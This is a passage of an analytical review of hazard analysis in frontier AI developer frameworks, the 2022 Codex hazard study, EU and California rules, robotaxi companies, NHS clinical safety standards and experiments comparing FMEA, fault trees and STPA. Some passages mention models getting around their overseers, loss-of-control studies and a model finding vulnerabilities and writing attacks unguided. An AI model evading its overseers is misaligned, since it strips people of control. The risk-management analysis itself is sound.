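The six indicators in the risk assessment grade are tests for dangerous capabilities, the effort put into drawing those capabilities out, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, independent review of the evaluations, external testing before release, and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. Despite the grade's name, a company could get top marks on all six without listing its hazards. Risk identification is instead an indicator under safety frameworks, next to three others with almost the same names as SaferAI's areas. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two assessments on safety frameworks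 is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Assessments of xAI disagree. Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 22% for risk identification, level with Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. xAI has published the most concrete account of how a disaster could unfold, but it is among the companies with the least evidence of acting on that analysis.

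### The hazard analysis of Codex

The main documented exception is several years old. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI analysed Codex, an early language model trained to write code, which customers would use through a programming interface. The method resembled a preliminary system hazard analysis, which goes through a whole system by source of hazard and then ranks the hazards found. Heidy Khlaaf did the work while at OpenAI. She used neither FMEA nor fault trees, and a year after the paper she called both unsuitable for AI.

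The team began by measuring what Codex could do, because nobody understood well how such a model fails. Codex handled two or three interdependent variables, for instance, but struggled with four or more. The team then searched six groups of hazard sources:

- applications of the model
- alignment, meaning how far the model does what its user intends
- the design of the system and its documentation
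- legal oversight
- defence and security
- economic and environmental effects

Standard severity scales did not cover what a language model can do to people, so the team wrote down four losses of its own: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement with serious consequences. Each hazard then got a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The pair determined who had to decide. A 2B meant stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately, a 2C went to upper management, and a 4C needed no review at all. Three of the hazards came out like this:

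| Hazard | Before controls | After controls | Decision after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex makes it easier to build weapons and other safety-critical systems | 1E | 3E | Acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias against some groups | 2B | 2C | Upper management accepts or rejects the risk |
| Codex continues buggy code with more bugs | 2B | 2C | Upper management accepts or rejects the risk |

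This is recognisably hazard analysis, since each row also lists the events that would trigger the hazard, its effects, the controls and a way to check them. Some of the ratings are hard to follow, though. In the first row, the controls limit how fast people can use Codex and how many helper functions it generates. These limits would presumably make a disaster less likely, yet the team left the probability unchanged and lowered the severity from catastrophic to major. The new rating, 3E, leads to the same decision as the original 1E.

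The team rated the hazard improbable, the E in that row, because Codex could only write code for narrow, tightly specified problems, and it asked for continuous evaluation in case that changed. Newer models are less limited. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos was finding thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and writing working attacks without human guidance. If an analyst changed the E to a C for a newer model, the rating would be 1C, and under the table's rules the company would have to stop operations.

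Khlaaf and colleagues published only sample rows from their hazard analysis because of limited space, so nobody outside OpenAI can count the hazards, compare them with a second team's list or see what upper management decided about the two rows that reached it. The paper is good evidence that a leading developer used hazard analysis on a language model, but it gives almost no indication of how well the analysis worked.

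It does cover harms that the later frameworks mostly leave aside. OpenAI's current framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The example in the bias row, software that assumes everyone is either a man or a woman, falls far below that threshold. A company may well have other processes for such harms, but its frontier framework is not the place to look for them.

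Since then, the published applications of STPA to frontier AI have come from outside researchers. Mylius concludes that the method can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Two other papers use it to study how people could lose control of AI systems: *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). These researchers worked with generic or published scenarios, so their studies show that an analyst can apply STPA to such systems but not that any developer does.

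### What the rules in Europe and California require

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for the most advanced models. Companies that sign it promise a structured process for identifying "systemic" risks, roughly those that could do harm on a large scale:

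1. List the risks that could arise from the model, using an appendix of risk types, information about similar models, and records of incidents and near misses.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk, and decide which ones the model poses.
3. Add the risks that the Code specifies for everyone.
4. Develop scenarios for each risk.

They must then model each risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and estimate its probability and severity. Their testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. These requirements go well beyond the typical framework in 2025, especially on unknown risks, where every company scored close to zero.

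The Code's measures on identifying and analysing risks don't name a hazard analysis technique. A company could meet them with STPA or FMEA, or perhaps with a few workshops and a table of scenarios, depending on what the regulator accepts as state of the art. Under the Code, the company can estimate risk using a matrix with entries such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". OpenAI drew up a similar matrix for Codex.

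California's SB 53 requires less. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, none of which is a search for kinds of risk that no one has listed yet. The framework must describe how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do when a model reaches one. It must also cover risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

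One of those topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A suitable standard could bring in hazard analysis indirectly, as ISO 26262 does for cars, but Carlucci and colleagues write that no established risk management standard for general-purpose AI exists yet.

The law may also discourage developers from writing detailed frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and a developer can break a promise to do an STPA before every release much more easily than a promise to "consider relevant risks". Martelaro and colleagues' interviews found that fear of liability kept some organisations from looking for hazards. The same fear could keep a company that does analyse hazards from saying so in its framework.

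### What silence in a document proves

A company may do more than it publishes, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Carlucci and colleagues had the same problem when they used public sources to reconstruct a typical developer's safety organisation. They found nobody named as responsible for four tasks, including assessing catastrophic risk, but did not conclude that nobody was responsible. A policy on catastrophic risk also wouldn't need to cover the ethics reviews that Rismani and colleagues heard about.

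Developers can have respectable reasons for withholding a hazard analysis. For example, a careful list of ways to misuse a model gives some help to people who want to misuse it. California allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and Anthropic's policy permits similar ones in its risk reports. That policy is not the whole record, because the company also has a second framework, which it announced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that the company's August 2026 report revealed a lot of new information that it had not been obliged to share.

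These reasons apply much more to the contents of an analysis than to its existence. A company reveals nothing sensitive by saying that its engineers carried out an FMEA of the training process, and OpenAI's Codex paper disclosed much more than that without publishing the full list. A company's silence about the method is some, but not strong, evidence that it doesn't use it.

### The case for methods made for frontier AI

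Another possible explanation is that developers know the older methods and have good reasons not to use them. Carlucci and colleagues favour hazard analysis, but they chose not to use several of these methods in their own study of loss of control. Fault trees and bow-ties assume an identifiable triggering event, which may not exist if people lose control gradually. HAZOP needs a process with a clear design intent, and FMEA handles interactions between components poorly. They also think the risk can't be quantified, because there is no record of past catastrophes to estimate from and no accepted way to break the path to a catastrophe into steps.

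Stelling and colleagues add that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that some AI accidents might be too large or too permanent to learn from. AI capabilities can also improve quickly and unpredictably. On this view, it makes sense to focus on testing each new model for dangerous capabilities and to tie safeguards to the results, as most of the frameworks do. Anthropic reports that it found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

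Much of this is a persuasive argument against copying an FMEA template from a car factory, but it doesn't justify the near-zero scores for finding unknown risks. A capability threshold can only cover a danger that somebody has already thought of, and the speed and surprise cited in these arguments make the present list more likely to be incomplete. Carlucci and colleagues argue that companies should do both, because testing a model does not reveal weaknesses in the organisation around it.

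The Codex team had already combined hazard analysis with testing in 2022. The analysis covered hazards well beyond what the tests had measured, including the risk that customers trust the code too much and stop checking it.

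## Adoption in automated driving and medical devices

Standards for cars and medical devices call for hazard analysis much more directly than the rules for frontier AI do. England's National Health Service (NHS) also has two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, for the software its hospitals use. Few of these documents are binding on their own.

| Standard | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | A HARA, then safety goals, each with an integrity level that sets how rigorous the engineering must be | Voluntary, though carmakers often write it into contracts with suppliers |
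| ISO 21448 (cars) | A search for hazards that arise without a malfunction, including from the specification and data of learned components | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | A safety case, with arguments that the training data are acceptable and that the function copes with varied data | Voluntary |
| ISO 14971 (medical devices) | Identifying hazards, estimating and controlling the risks, and continuing to check once the device is in use | Voluntary, but EU and US law require risk management, and following the standard is the usual way to show it |
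| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (health software in England) | A clinical risk assessment by the manufacturer, and another by each organisation that deploys the product | NHS bodies must "have regard to" them |

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated vehicles. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), developers there largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough.

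The split between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 matters for machine learning. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) notes that ISO 26262 defines functional safety in terms of hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. When the hypothetical car's detector misses a man in a dark coat, it has arguably not malfunctioned, so the miss falls under ISO 21448.

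### What automated-driving companies publish

Most public information about hazard analysis at these companies comes from the companies themselves. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo wrote that it used FMEA, fault trees and other hazard analysis to set safety requirements for its hardware. It said it had also found STPA important for complex systems because the method may be better at identifying dangerous interactions between components. Waymo gave the least detail about its analysis of the software that decides how the car behaves, where hazards are hardest to list. It said only that it had developed its own method and that the method was an integral part of design and release.

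In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025) set out the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a new version of its driving system is ready. The first is hazard analysis. Analysts look for causes of hazards in malfunctions, functions that aren't good enough, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. They estimate the probability and worst plausible severity of each cause before mitigation. Any cause whose risk exceeds the target must then be mitigated. The work is complete when the team has carried out every analysis in scope and has implemented and verified the resulting safety requirements.

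That last condition is good because it ties the analysis to the product. But Waymo tracks completion as percentage coverage, and a team can complete 100% of the analyses it planned and still miss a hazard. A separate criterion on severe crashes partly makes up for this by considering how often the company still discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury. Steady discoveries would mean that the list is unfinished. The frontier AI frameworks had almost nothing comparable in 2025.

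Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, released its own account in August 2026. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) reprints the company's text, which names STPA, FMEA, fault trees and HARA. For the vehicle itself, Zoox follows ISO 26262:

1. Engineers carry out a HARA.
2. They set safety goals and give each an integrity level.
3. They turn the goals into requirements for sensors, computers, actuator controllers and firmware.
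4. They use a variant of FMEA to check the hardware against its integrity levels, and fault trees to check whether redundancy and monitoring cover single faults.

For its driving software, Zoox uses hazard analysis and past safety data to help determine which scenarios to simulate, then weights the simulated crashes by how often its fleet encounters such conditions. Zoox also applies STPA to the work of its remote staff, who advise cars on request but don't drive them. The company says it uses the resulting scenarios to help design the staff's screens and as training exercises.

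Zoox combines the risks from software, vehicle and operations into predicted miles per collision, injury and death. A year earlier, Favarò and colleagues at Waymo wrote that such different sources of harm cannot currently be combined into a fully quantitative total. Waymo's caution seems better founded, because a total can include only hazards that someone has modelled or the fleet has already encountered. Zoox partly accepts this and tests rare emergencies separately.

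Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis three weeks before releasing the framework, after one of them, in Las Vegas, missed heavy smoke and entered the scene of an active fire (The Next Web, *Zoox has shown its safety workings, three weeks after recalling every robotaxi*, 2026). The company doesn't publish its safety target or its current figure, and its description of the method doesn't include the hazards it found. So outsiders can't tell whether the analysts overlooked smoke or listed it and underestimated it.

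Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, also relies on a safety case. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes separate cases for driving with and without a human operator on board. According to early slides from Aurora, the company used a HARA to limit the conditions in which its vehicles drove, either by avoiding a risky situation or by training the operator to take over.

### Where practitioners find the standards lacking

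Practitioners are less confident in hazard analysis than the company documents suggest. *System Safety Practice* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) reports an online survey of 124 safety practitioners, with a focus on Europe. The respondents worked on safety-critical systems in general, not specifically on machine learning. They generally agreed that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and the memory of earlier projects, that safety is occasionally a cost-benefit question, and that current standards reach their limits in highly automated systems.

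Those statements were based on the researchers' own earlier work, and people agree with a ready-made complaint more readily than they raise one. But the earlier work had found similar concerns. In seven interviews, practitioners from aviation, rail and the car industry said their methods were appropriate for now but likely to fall short as automation increased. In online forums, some practitioners worried that hazard analyses might be incomplete.

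Gleirscher and Nyokabi also searched for published empirical studies of how well the approaches in use prevent software and control systems from contributing to hazards, and found none. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had already published their experiment, but it measured what analysts found, not whether any system became safer.

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people. Eight worked at five companies, in fields from telecommunications to automated driving, and two were academics with industry experience. Five of the ten said the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing machine-learning models. One pointed out that ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but only a process to follow for software.

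The interviewees had trouble specifying training data. A requirement might call for images in varied weather, but nobody could say how many should show rain, snow or darkness. Four interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs, so they couldn't describe how it fails, which an FMEA of the model would require. In one case, this was because the supplier wouldn't disclose the details.

Teams often avoided the problem by adding a conventional monitor to check the model's output and basing the safety argument on the monitor. One interviewee objected that this made safety depend on the monitor instead of the model, when it should come from both. Another said that the monitor reduced the number of correct detections. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that a standard influenced a design, and not all the engineers involved thought this improved it.

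### Torc's FMEA of the training process

Torc Robotics, another developer of self-driving lorries, has addressed the same gap by analysing how engineers build a model rather than the model's internals. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues argue in *The ML FMEA* that ISO 21448, UL 4600 and the newer ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, all call for rigour in machine learning without prescribing specific techniques for the whole process. Most of the team worked at Torc, and Seifert worked at the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

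Their starting point is the process FMEA that factories use. They divide machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model, and supply a template with failure modes and mitigations already filled in. These are some of the early entries:

| Step | Failure mode | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | The team gives the wrong requests priority, which biases the model | Ask experts in the field what the data should cover |
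| Collect data | Collection takes so long that the data are out of date, for example because the season has changed | Set limits on season, place, time of day and weather |
| Ingest data | Camera, radar and lidar readings are out of step | Time-stamp the readings and compare the sensors |
| Validate data | Anomalies go unnoticed and bias the model | Check automatically for outliers, gaps and duplicates |

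Participants in the study by Rismani and colleagues expected trouble dividing a model into functions, but a process has steps that people can name, and somebody is usually responsible for each one. In the template, the hypothetical car's shortage of night-time images clearly belongs under the request for data.

Users of the template still need to judge whether its suggested mitigations fit the hazard. For slow data ingestion, which can leave a model training on outdated information, the template suggests checking the data for integrity, accuracy and completeness, but data can pass all three checks and still be out of date. Schmitt and colleagues also acknowledge that machine-learning experts typically know the mitigations already and apply them when a model performs badly. The FMEA gives them a reason to go through the mitigations beforehand. The paper describes a method and a template but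 doesn't report how many hazards teams found with them, and a company's account of its own method isn't enough to establish how well the method works.

### How many NHS tools have their safety documents

The best count of compliance comes from the NHS. Its standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers to assess the clinical risks of their products, and DCB0160 requires each organisation that deploys a product to assess the risks of using it there. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees each assessment, and a report summarises the resulting safety case.

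For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of these, 204 replied and 178 gave usable figures, which covered 14,747 deployments of digital health technology. A product in use at ten hospitals counts as ten deployments, because each hospital needs its own assessment.

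| Safety reports on file | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only (DCB0129) | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only (DCB0160) | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question.) The median organisation had both reports for 25.6% of its tools. Thirteen organisations had both for every tool, including one with 50 tools, and 16 had no fully assured tools.

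An organisation may have no report on file even though the hazard analysis was done. One replied that suppliers should provide the DCB0129 report by default but that nobody recorded it. This explanation is less convincing for DCB0160, because the hospital writes that report itself, and only about 22% of deployments had one. Organisations also disagreed about what to count, with some trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) listing three systems and others more than 1,000. Organisations that left out awkward systems probably appear more compliant than they are.

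Two of the researchers have ties to a consultancy that sells clinical safety services, so they have an interest in the problem looking serious. However, the figures come from the NHS organisations themselves, which had little reason to understate their compliance.

Oskrochi and colleagues do not report how many of the 14,747 deployments use AI, and the number would be hard to get. When the hospital trust DBTH (2025) refused a different request on grounds of cost, it explained that many system owners may not record their systems as AI in a searchable form. In January 2026 a health minister told Parliament that the government did not know how many AI tools for triage or patient flow were in emergency departments (Parallel Parliament, *Accident and Emergency Departments*, 2026). The 17.3% therefore applies to hospital software in general, and the rate for AI tools could be higher or lower.

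AI tools appear to have the same problem. HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* reports that NHS England warned trusts and GPs against adopting "non-compliant" AI technology. Grimes and Oskrochi, two of the same researchers, write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* (2025) that an NHS England letter about ambient voice tools revealed that many clinicians did not know their legal obligations. Inspectors have since begun to ask about GP practices, which the freedom-of-information study left out. According to HTN (2026), the care regulator says in its guidance that it expects practices to keep a hazard log and risk assessments for AI tools.

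### Analysis or paperwork

Oskrochi and colleagues call the two NHS standards legal requirements, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a weaker duty. Care organisations must only "have regard to" the present versions, although newer legislation allows future versions to be binding on them and on suppliers. No central body monitors compliance. The low figures therefore reflect a weak duty without central monitoring, and are poor evidence about mandates with inspections and penalties.

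The driving companies appear to do far more hazard analysis than the hospitals, even without a federal performance standard. They have strong reasons to do it, since a single crash can take a whole fleet off the road, and each company analyses one main product while a hospital has dozens. The comparison is also uneven because the hospitals had to answer an outsider's questions, while the companies chose what to publish. None of the company documents traces a hazard from the analysis to a changed part and then to a measured drop in risk, so they do not show that the analysis made the car safer.

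Even a complete set of NHS reports would not show how well the hazard analysis was done. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the safety cases, and they know of some that were barely adapted templates, some that nobody updated after the system changed, and some that one organisation took from another without adapting them to local conditions. Clinical safety officers typically qualify after nine to 12 hours of training. McInerney, Scott and Johnson built a cancer risk calculator for GPs under the EU's medical device rules. In *Are Regulations Safe?*, they considered it unclear whether existing and planned regulations do enough to protect patients.

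NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in 2025, with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted the requirements to remain mandatory, and they called for stronger tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for ignoring the rules. They also said the standards fail to cover AI, among other subjects.

A shortage of safety officers would soon limit enforcement. In August 2026, BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* announced a follow-up analysis by the same researchers, which found that trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The average trust in the first study had 107 tools, so each full-time officer would cover about 80 and have less than three working days a year for each. Free-text replies suggested that actual capacity was lower because most officers had other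 duties. Officers under pressure to produce the missing reports would have a strong incentive to copy them.

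## A controlled experiment with fault trees, FMEA and STPA

To measure how much a method helps people find, researchers have to give several teams the same system to analyze, each with a different method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did this with fault trees, FMEA and STPA at the University of Stuttgart in late 2014, and knew of no earlier controlled experiment comparing the three. None of their systems used machine learning.

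The 21 participants were students with some background in embedded software, the kind that runs inside machines. Most were new to safety analysis, and the five who had studied it knew fault trees or FMEA. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of seven, and each group used each method once, on a different system:

| System | Complexity | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
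| Train doors | Low | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Medium | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | High | Group A | Group C | Group B |

This design is good for such a small experiment. An unusually able group would help each method once, as would an easy system, so neither would favour one method over the others. All the groups started with the train doors and finished with the aircraft, so no method benefited more than another from practice.

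Each group first heard an hour's lecture on safety engineering. For each task, it then had two hours of training in the method, mostly exercises, and up to two hours to do the analysis. The students worked on paper so that differences between software tools would not affect the results. They wrote down requirements individually, then compared them and agreed on a common list, producing nine lists in all.

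The lists contained software safety requirements, not hazards. For the train doors, one requirement would be that the controller must never open a door while the train is moving. One hazard can lead to several requirements, so the counts are a poor measure of how many hazards the students thought of.

### STPA produced the longest lists and took the most time

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured "recall", a method's share of all the requirements, and "coverage", its share of all the types of requirement, such as those dealing with missing input or wrong output. These are the means over the three systems:

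| Measure | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Coverage | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

(The discussion in the paper gives mean coverage as 0.30 for fault trees and 0.60 for FMEA, but according to its own table those are the medians.)

All three differences in recall were statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good, was 0.001 for STPA against fault trees, 0.021 for STPA against FMEA and 0.044 for FMEA against fault trees. STPA took significantly longer than the other two methods, which took about the same time as each other.

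The reported p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. They can be reproduced from the published means and standard deviations only without a correction for making three comparisons, each of which adds a chance of a false positive. After a strict correction, which multiplies each p-value by three, only the p-value for STPA's lead over fault trees stays below 0.05. The p-value for its lead over FMEA rises to 0.063, and milder corrections leave it close to 0.05.

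The paper reports no separate test for coverage. The same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.6 for STPA against FMEA, so the experiment offers almost no evidence that STPA finds more types of requirement than FMEA does.

### What "recall" measured

The denominator for recall was the number of requirements that all three methods produced together, and the three means add up to 1. One can go further, because a mean, a median and a standard deviation are enough to work out three results. The recall figures for the individual systems must have been roughly these, although the paper doesn't reveal which row belongs to which system:

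| Fault tree | FMEA | STPA | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The total almost certainly counts repeated requirements each time they appear. Three groups studying the same train door very likely wrote some of the same requirements, and if the researchers had counted each of those only once in the total, the row would add up to more than 1. The figures are therefore shares of output and not quite pooled recall, which requires merging the duplicates first.

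The difference matters because a reader could take a recall of 0.443 to mean that the STPA groups missed more than half of the requirements there were to find. The first row fits lists of four, six and nine requirements, and the published numbers would be the same whether or not those lists overlapped. If the list of nine contained everything on the other two, there were only nine distinct requirements, and true pooled recall was 44% for the fault tree, 67% for FMEA and 100% for STPA. With no overlap, there were 19, and the figures were 21%, 32% and 47%.

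STPA's list is one and a half times as long as FMEA's in both cases, so the comparison of lengths still holds. But a company that already does FMEA can't tell from the shares whether STPA would add anything, or whether it could then drop FMEA.

Four, six and nine are the smallest whole numbers that give these shares, but lists of eight, 12 and 18 would also fit. If the lists were as short as four, six and nine, an FMEA group that split two of its six requirements in half would have had eight, compared with nine for STPA.

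### Dividing by time

The STPA groups worked longer, which could explain part of their lead. Dividing the mean scores by the mean times gives the following:

| Per hour of analysis | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Share of requirement types | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

In output per hour, STPA's lead over FMEA in requirements shrinks from 36% to about 10%, FMEA moves ahead on types, and fault trees come last on both measures. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that fault trees and FMEA "seem to be more efficient than STPA", but they judge efficiency only by the time taken.

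The length of the lists fits Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more than the older methods. STPA took the students almost a quarter longer than FMEA, which doesn't fit their claim that it costs much less, but a two-hour exercise is poor evidence about the effort a real project needs.

The hourly rates also assume that the FMEA groups would have kept finding requirements at the same pace if they had continued, which they probably wouldn't have. Every group using FMEA or a fault tree stopped at least 20 minutes before the deadline, perhaps because it had run out of ideas. By the same arithmetic as before, one STPA group used the full 120 minutes, so the deadline may have cut its list short.

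Abdulkhaleq and Wagner argue that for a safety-critical system, finding more is probably worth the extra time. That seems right for an extra 22 minutes. A fairer test would have given the FMEA groups useful work for those minutes, such as drawing a small fault tree for their worst failure mode.

### Ease and clarity

After each task, the students rated the method by answering 12 questions on a five-point scale. All three methods had a median of 4 for both clarity and ease of use, and none of the differences was significant. The difference in ease of use between FMEA and STPA came fairly close (p = 0.064). With only 21 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

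The methods differed more on individual questions. Most students found it easy to draw a fault tree or an FMEA table, but the most common answer for STPA's diagrams and tables was neutral. FMEA did best on ease of learning and worst on documenting software requirements, where the most common answer was that its table did not make this easy. Students rated fault trees highly for having a clear procedure, but they most often disagreed with the statement that fault trees never confused them.

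The abstract reports no significant difference in how applicable the students found the methods, but the results show that they rated STPA significantly more applicable than FMEA (p = 0.003). FMEA's combined score for clarity deserves little weight, because the answers to its four questions were only weakly related. Their internal consistency was 0.30, well below the 0.70 that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner give as sufficient.

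The machine-learning practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed expected STPA to be more work than FMEA. The students did need more time for STPA, but they weren't discouraged after two hours of training and an analysis of their own. However, students of embedded systems usually already know about sensors, controllers and feedback, which gave them an advantage over the many machine-learning developers who don't.

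### Doubts about the counting

Every requirement counted equally, whether it kept the doors shut on a moving train or dealt with a minor nuisance. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner don't report any check on whether the requirements were correct or important. An STPA group that wrote nine requirements, five of them trivial, would have scored higher than an FMEA group that wrote six serious ones.

The types of requirement came partly from a NASA guide to software safety and partly from Leveson's list of common control flaws, in a book that sets out the theory behind STPA. This probably helped STPA's coverage, because STPA teams learn to look for flaws such as missing feedback, which was one of the types. It can't have helped enormously, because FMEA scored nearly the same without that guidance.

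The researchers also had a stake in STPA. They predicted that it would do best, followed by FMEA and then fault trees. One of the three people who tried out the experiment beforehand was developing software for STPA, and all three knew the method well, so their advice on the training may have suited it better than the other methods. Abdulkhaleq later wrote a doctoral thesis on STPA, *A system-theoretic safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems* (2017). The author's note for the book version, *A System-Theoretic Safety Engineering Approach*, lists Leveson and Wagner as supervisors.

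None of this means that the researchers favoured STPA when counting. They assigned students at random and did not tell them the hypotheses. The weak point is that sorting requirements into types takes judgement, and the paper doesn't mention whether the person doing it knew which method each list came from.

The use of students as participants may matter less than one would expect, at least for listing hazards. In an experiment with bow-tie diagrams, Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues found that students covered most of the threats and consequences that experts had identified, and added some of their own. The students were weaker at deciding what to do about them. They concentrated on prevention, while experienced professionals also planned how to limit the damage afterwards. The Stuttgart experiment does not show whether experience helps equally with all methods. An engineer with 20 years of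 FMEA experience might well do better than a newcomer to STPA.

The choice of systems probably matters more for machine learning. Train doors, anti-lock brakes and collision avoidance all have a controller that reads sensors and issues commands or advice, the kind of arrangement STPA's diagram was designed to show. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner even took part of their description of the train doors from an article by Thomas and Leveson. The students also had functional and design documentation for each system. Nobody could write equally complete documentation for the detector in the invented car, and a method that outperforms others with good documentation might not do so without it.

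### Later experiments

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner planned to repeat the comparison with safety experts in industry, but no direct replication seems to have followed. Abdulkhaleq (2016) worked with industry on a case study of BMW's cruise control. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), was also a case study, not an experiment. A later Stuttgart experiment by Wang and Wagner (2018) had 44 students, twice as many as the original experiment, but it compared two ways of testing software. It used STPA for the safety analysis, so it can't show whether another method would have done better.

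Replication with professionals is feasible. In *Experimental comparison of two safety analysis methods and its replication*, Jung, Hoefig and colleagues (2013) compared two kinds of fault tree in an experiment with seven academics, then repeated it with 11 experts from industry.

Two later studies compared STPA with other methods that look at a whole system of people and equipment, but not with FMEA or fault trees. Both scored the findings against a reference analysis, which improves on the Stuttgart measure because it penalises false alarms as well as omissions.

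McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, tested four methods on a fictional workplace involving hazardous manual work. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false-alarm rate, and performed best overall. But each method had only one analyst, so STPA's result may reflect that analyst's skill rather than the method. The Stuttgart experiment, though small, was designed to avoid this problem.

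Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, had people apply STPA or one of two other methods, then checked how accurate the results were and whether the same people got similar results a second time. People using STPA again identified the most risks, but its accuracy and consistency were only weak to moderate and did not differ significantly from those of the other two methods. This is good reason for caution about the Stuttgart result, which is based on the length of the lists.

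FMEA and STPA did meet again in 2021, when Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, held three one-day workshops with eight or nine people from the mining industry at each. The participants analysed self-driving haul trucks, an automated coal-cutting operation underground and a remotely operated coal plant. They used four methods on each:

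- HAZID, a facilitated discussion of hazards that resembles what mines already do
- FMECA, which is FMEA with an added ranking by criticality
- SAfER, which asks how operators might respond to a situation, including by guessing or copying others
- STPA

The researchers found that all four methods identified similar information. The participants' average ratings, out of 5, were also close:

| Method | Ease of learning | Effectiveness |
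|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

Participants liked STPA's diagram because drawing it made the team agree on how people and machines interacted. They had trouble focusing FMECA on those interactions instead of on broken equipment. Hassall and colleagues suggest that a team draw the diagram first and then work through an FMECA of the control actions.

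The workshops can't show which method finds more hazards. The same people used all four methods on the same system, always in the same order, with HAZID first and STPA last. They had spent most of a day discussing the hazards before they reached STPA, so it is less surprising that STPA turned up much the same ones. They also had only about 75 minutes for each method, including the introduction, and none of the workshops produced a complete SAfER analysis.

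## Comparisons on automatic braking and autonomous machines

In their comparison, Sulaman and colleagues gave each method to a different person, whereas the same people used every method in the mining workshops. The system they analyzed warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and, if the driver doesn't respond, brakes the car and cuts the engine's torque. Its description, which they took from patents and published papers, includes no learned component.

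Sulaman et al. (2014), in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, had already analysed the system and judged the effort moderate. Beer, a consultant with 20 years of industry experience, then did an FMEA from the same documents without seeing the earlier results. Sulaman had at most five years' experience in the field. The two analyses took about the same time, although the researchers only estimated this afterwards.

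### Similar totals, different lists

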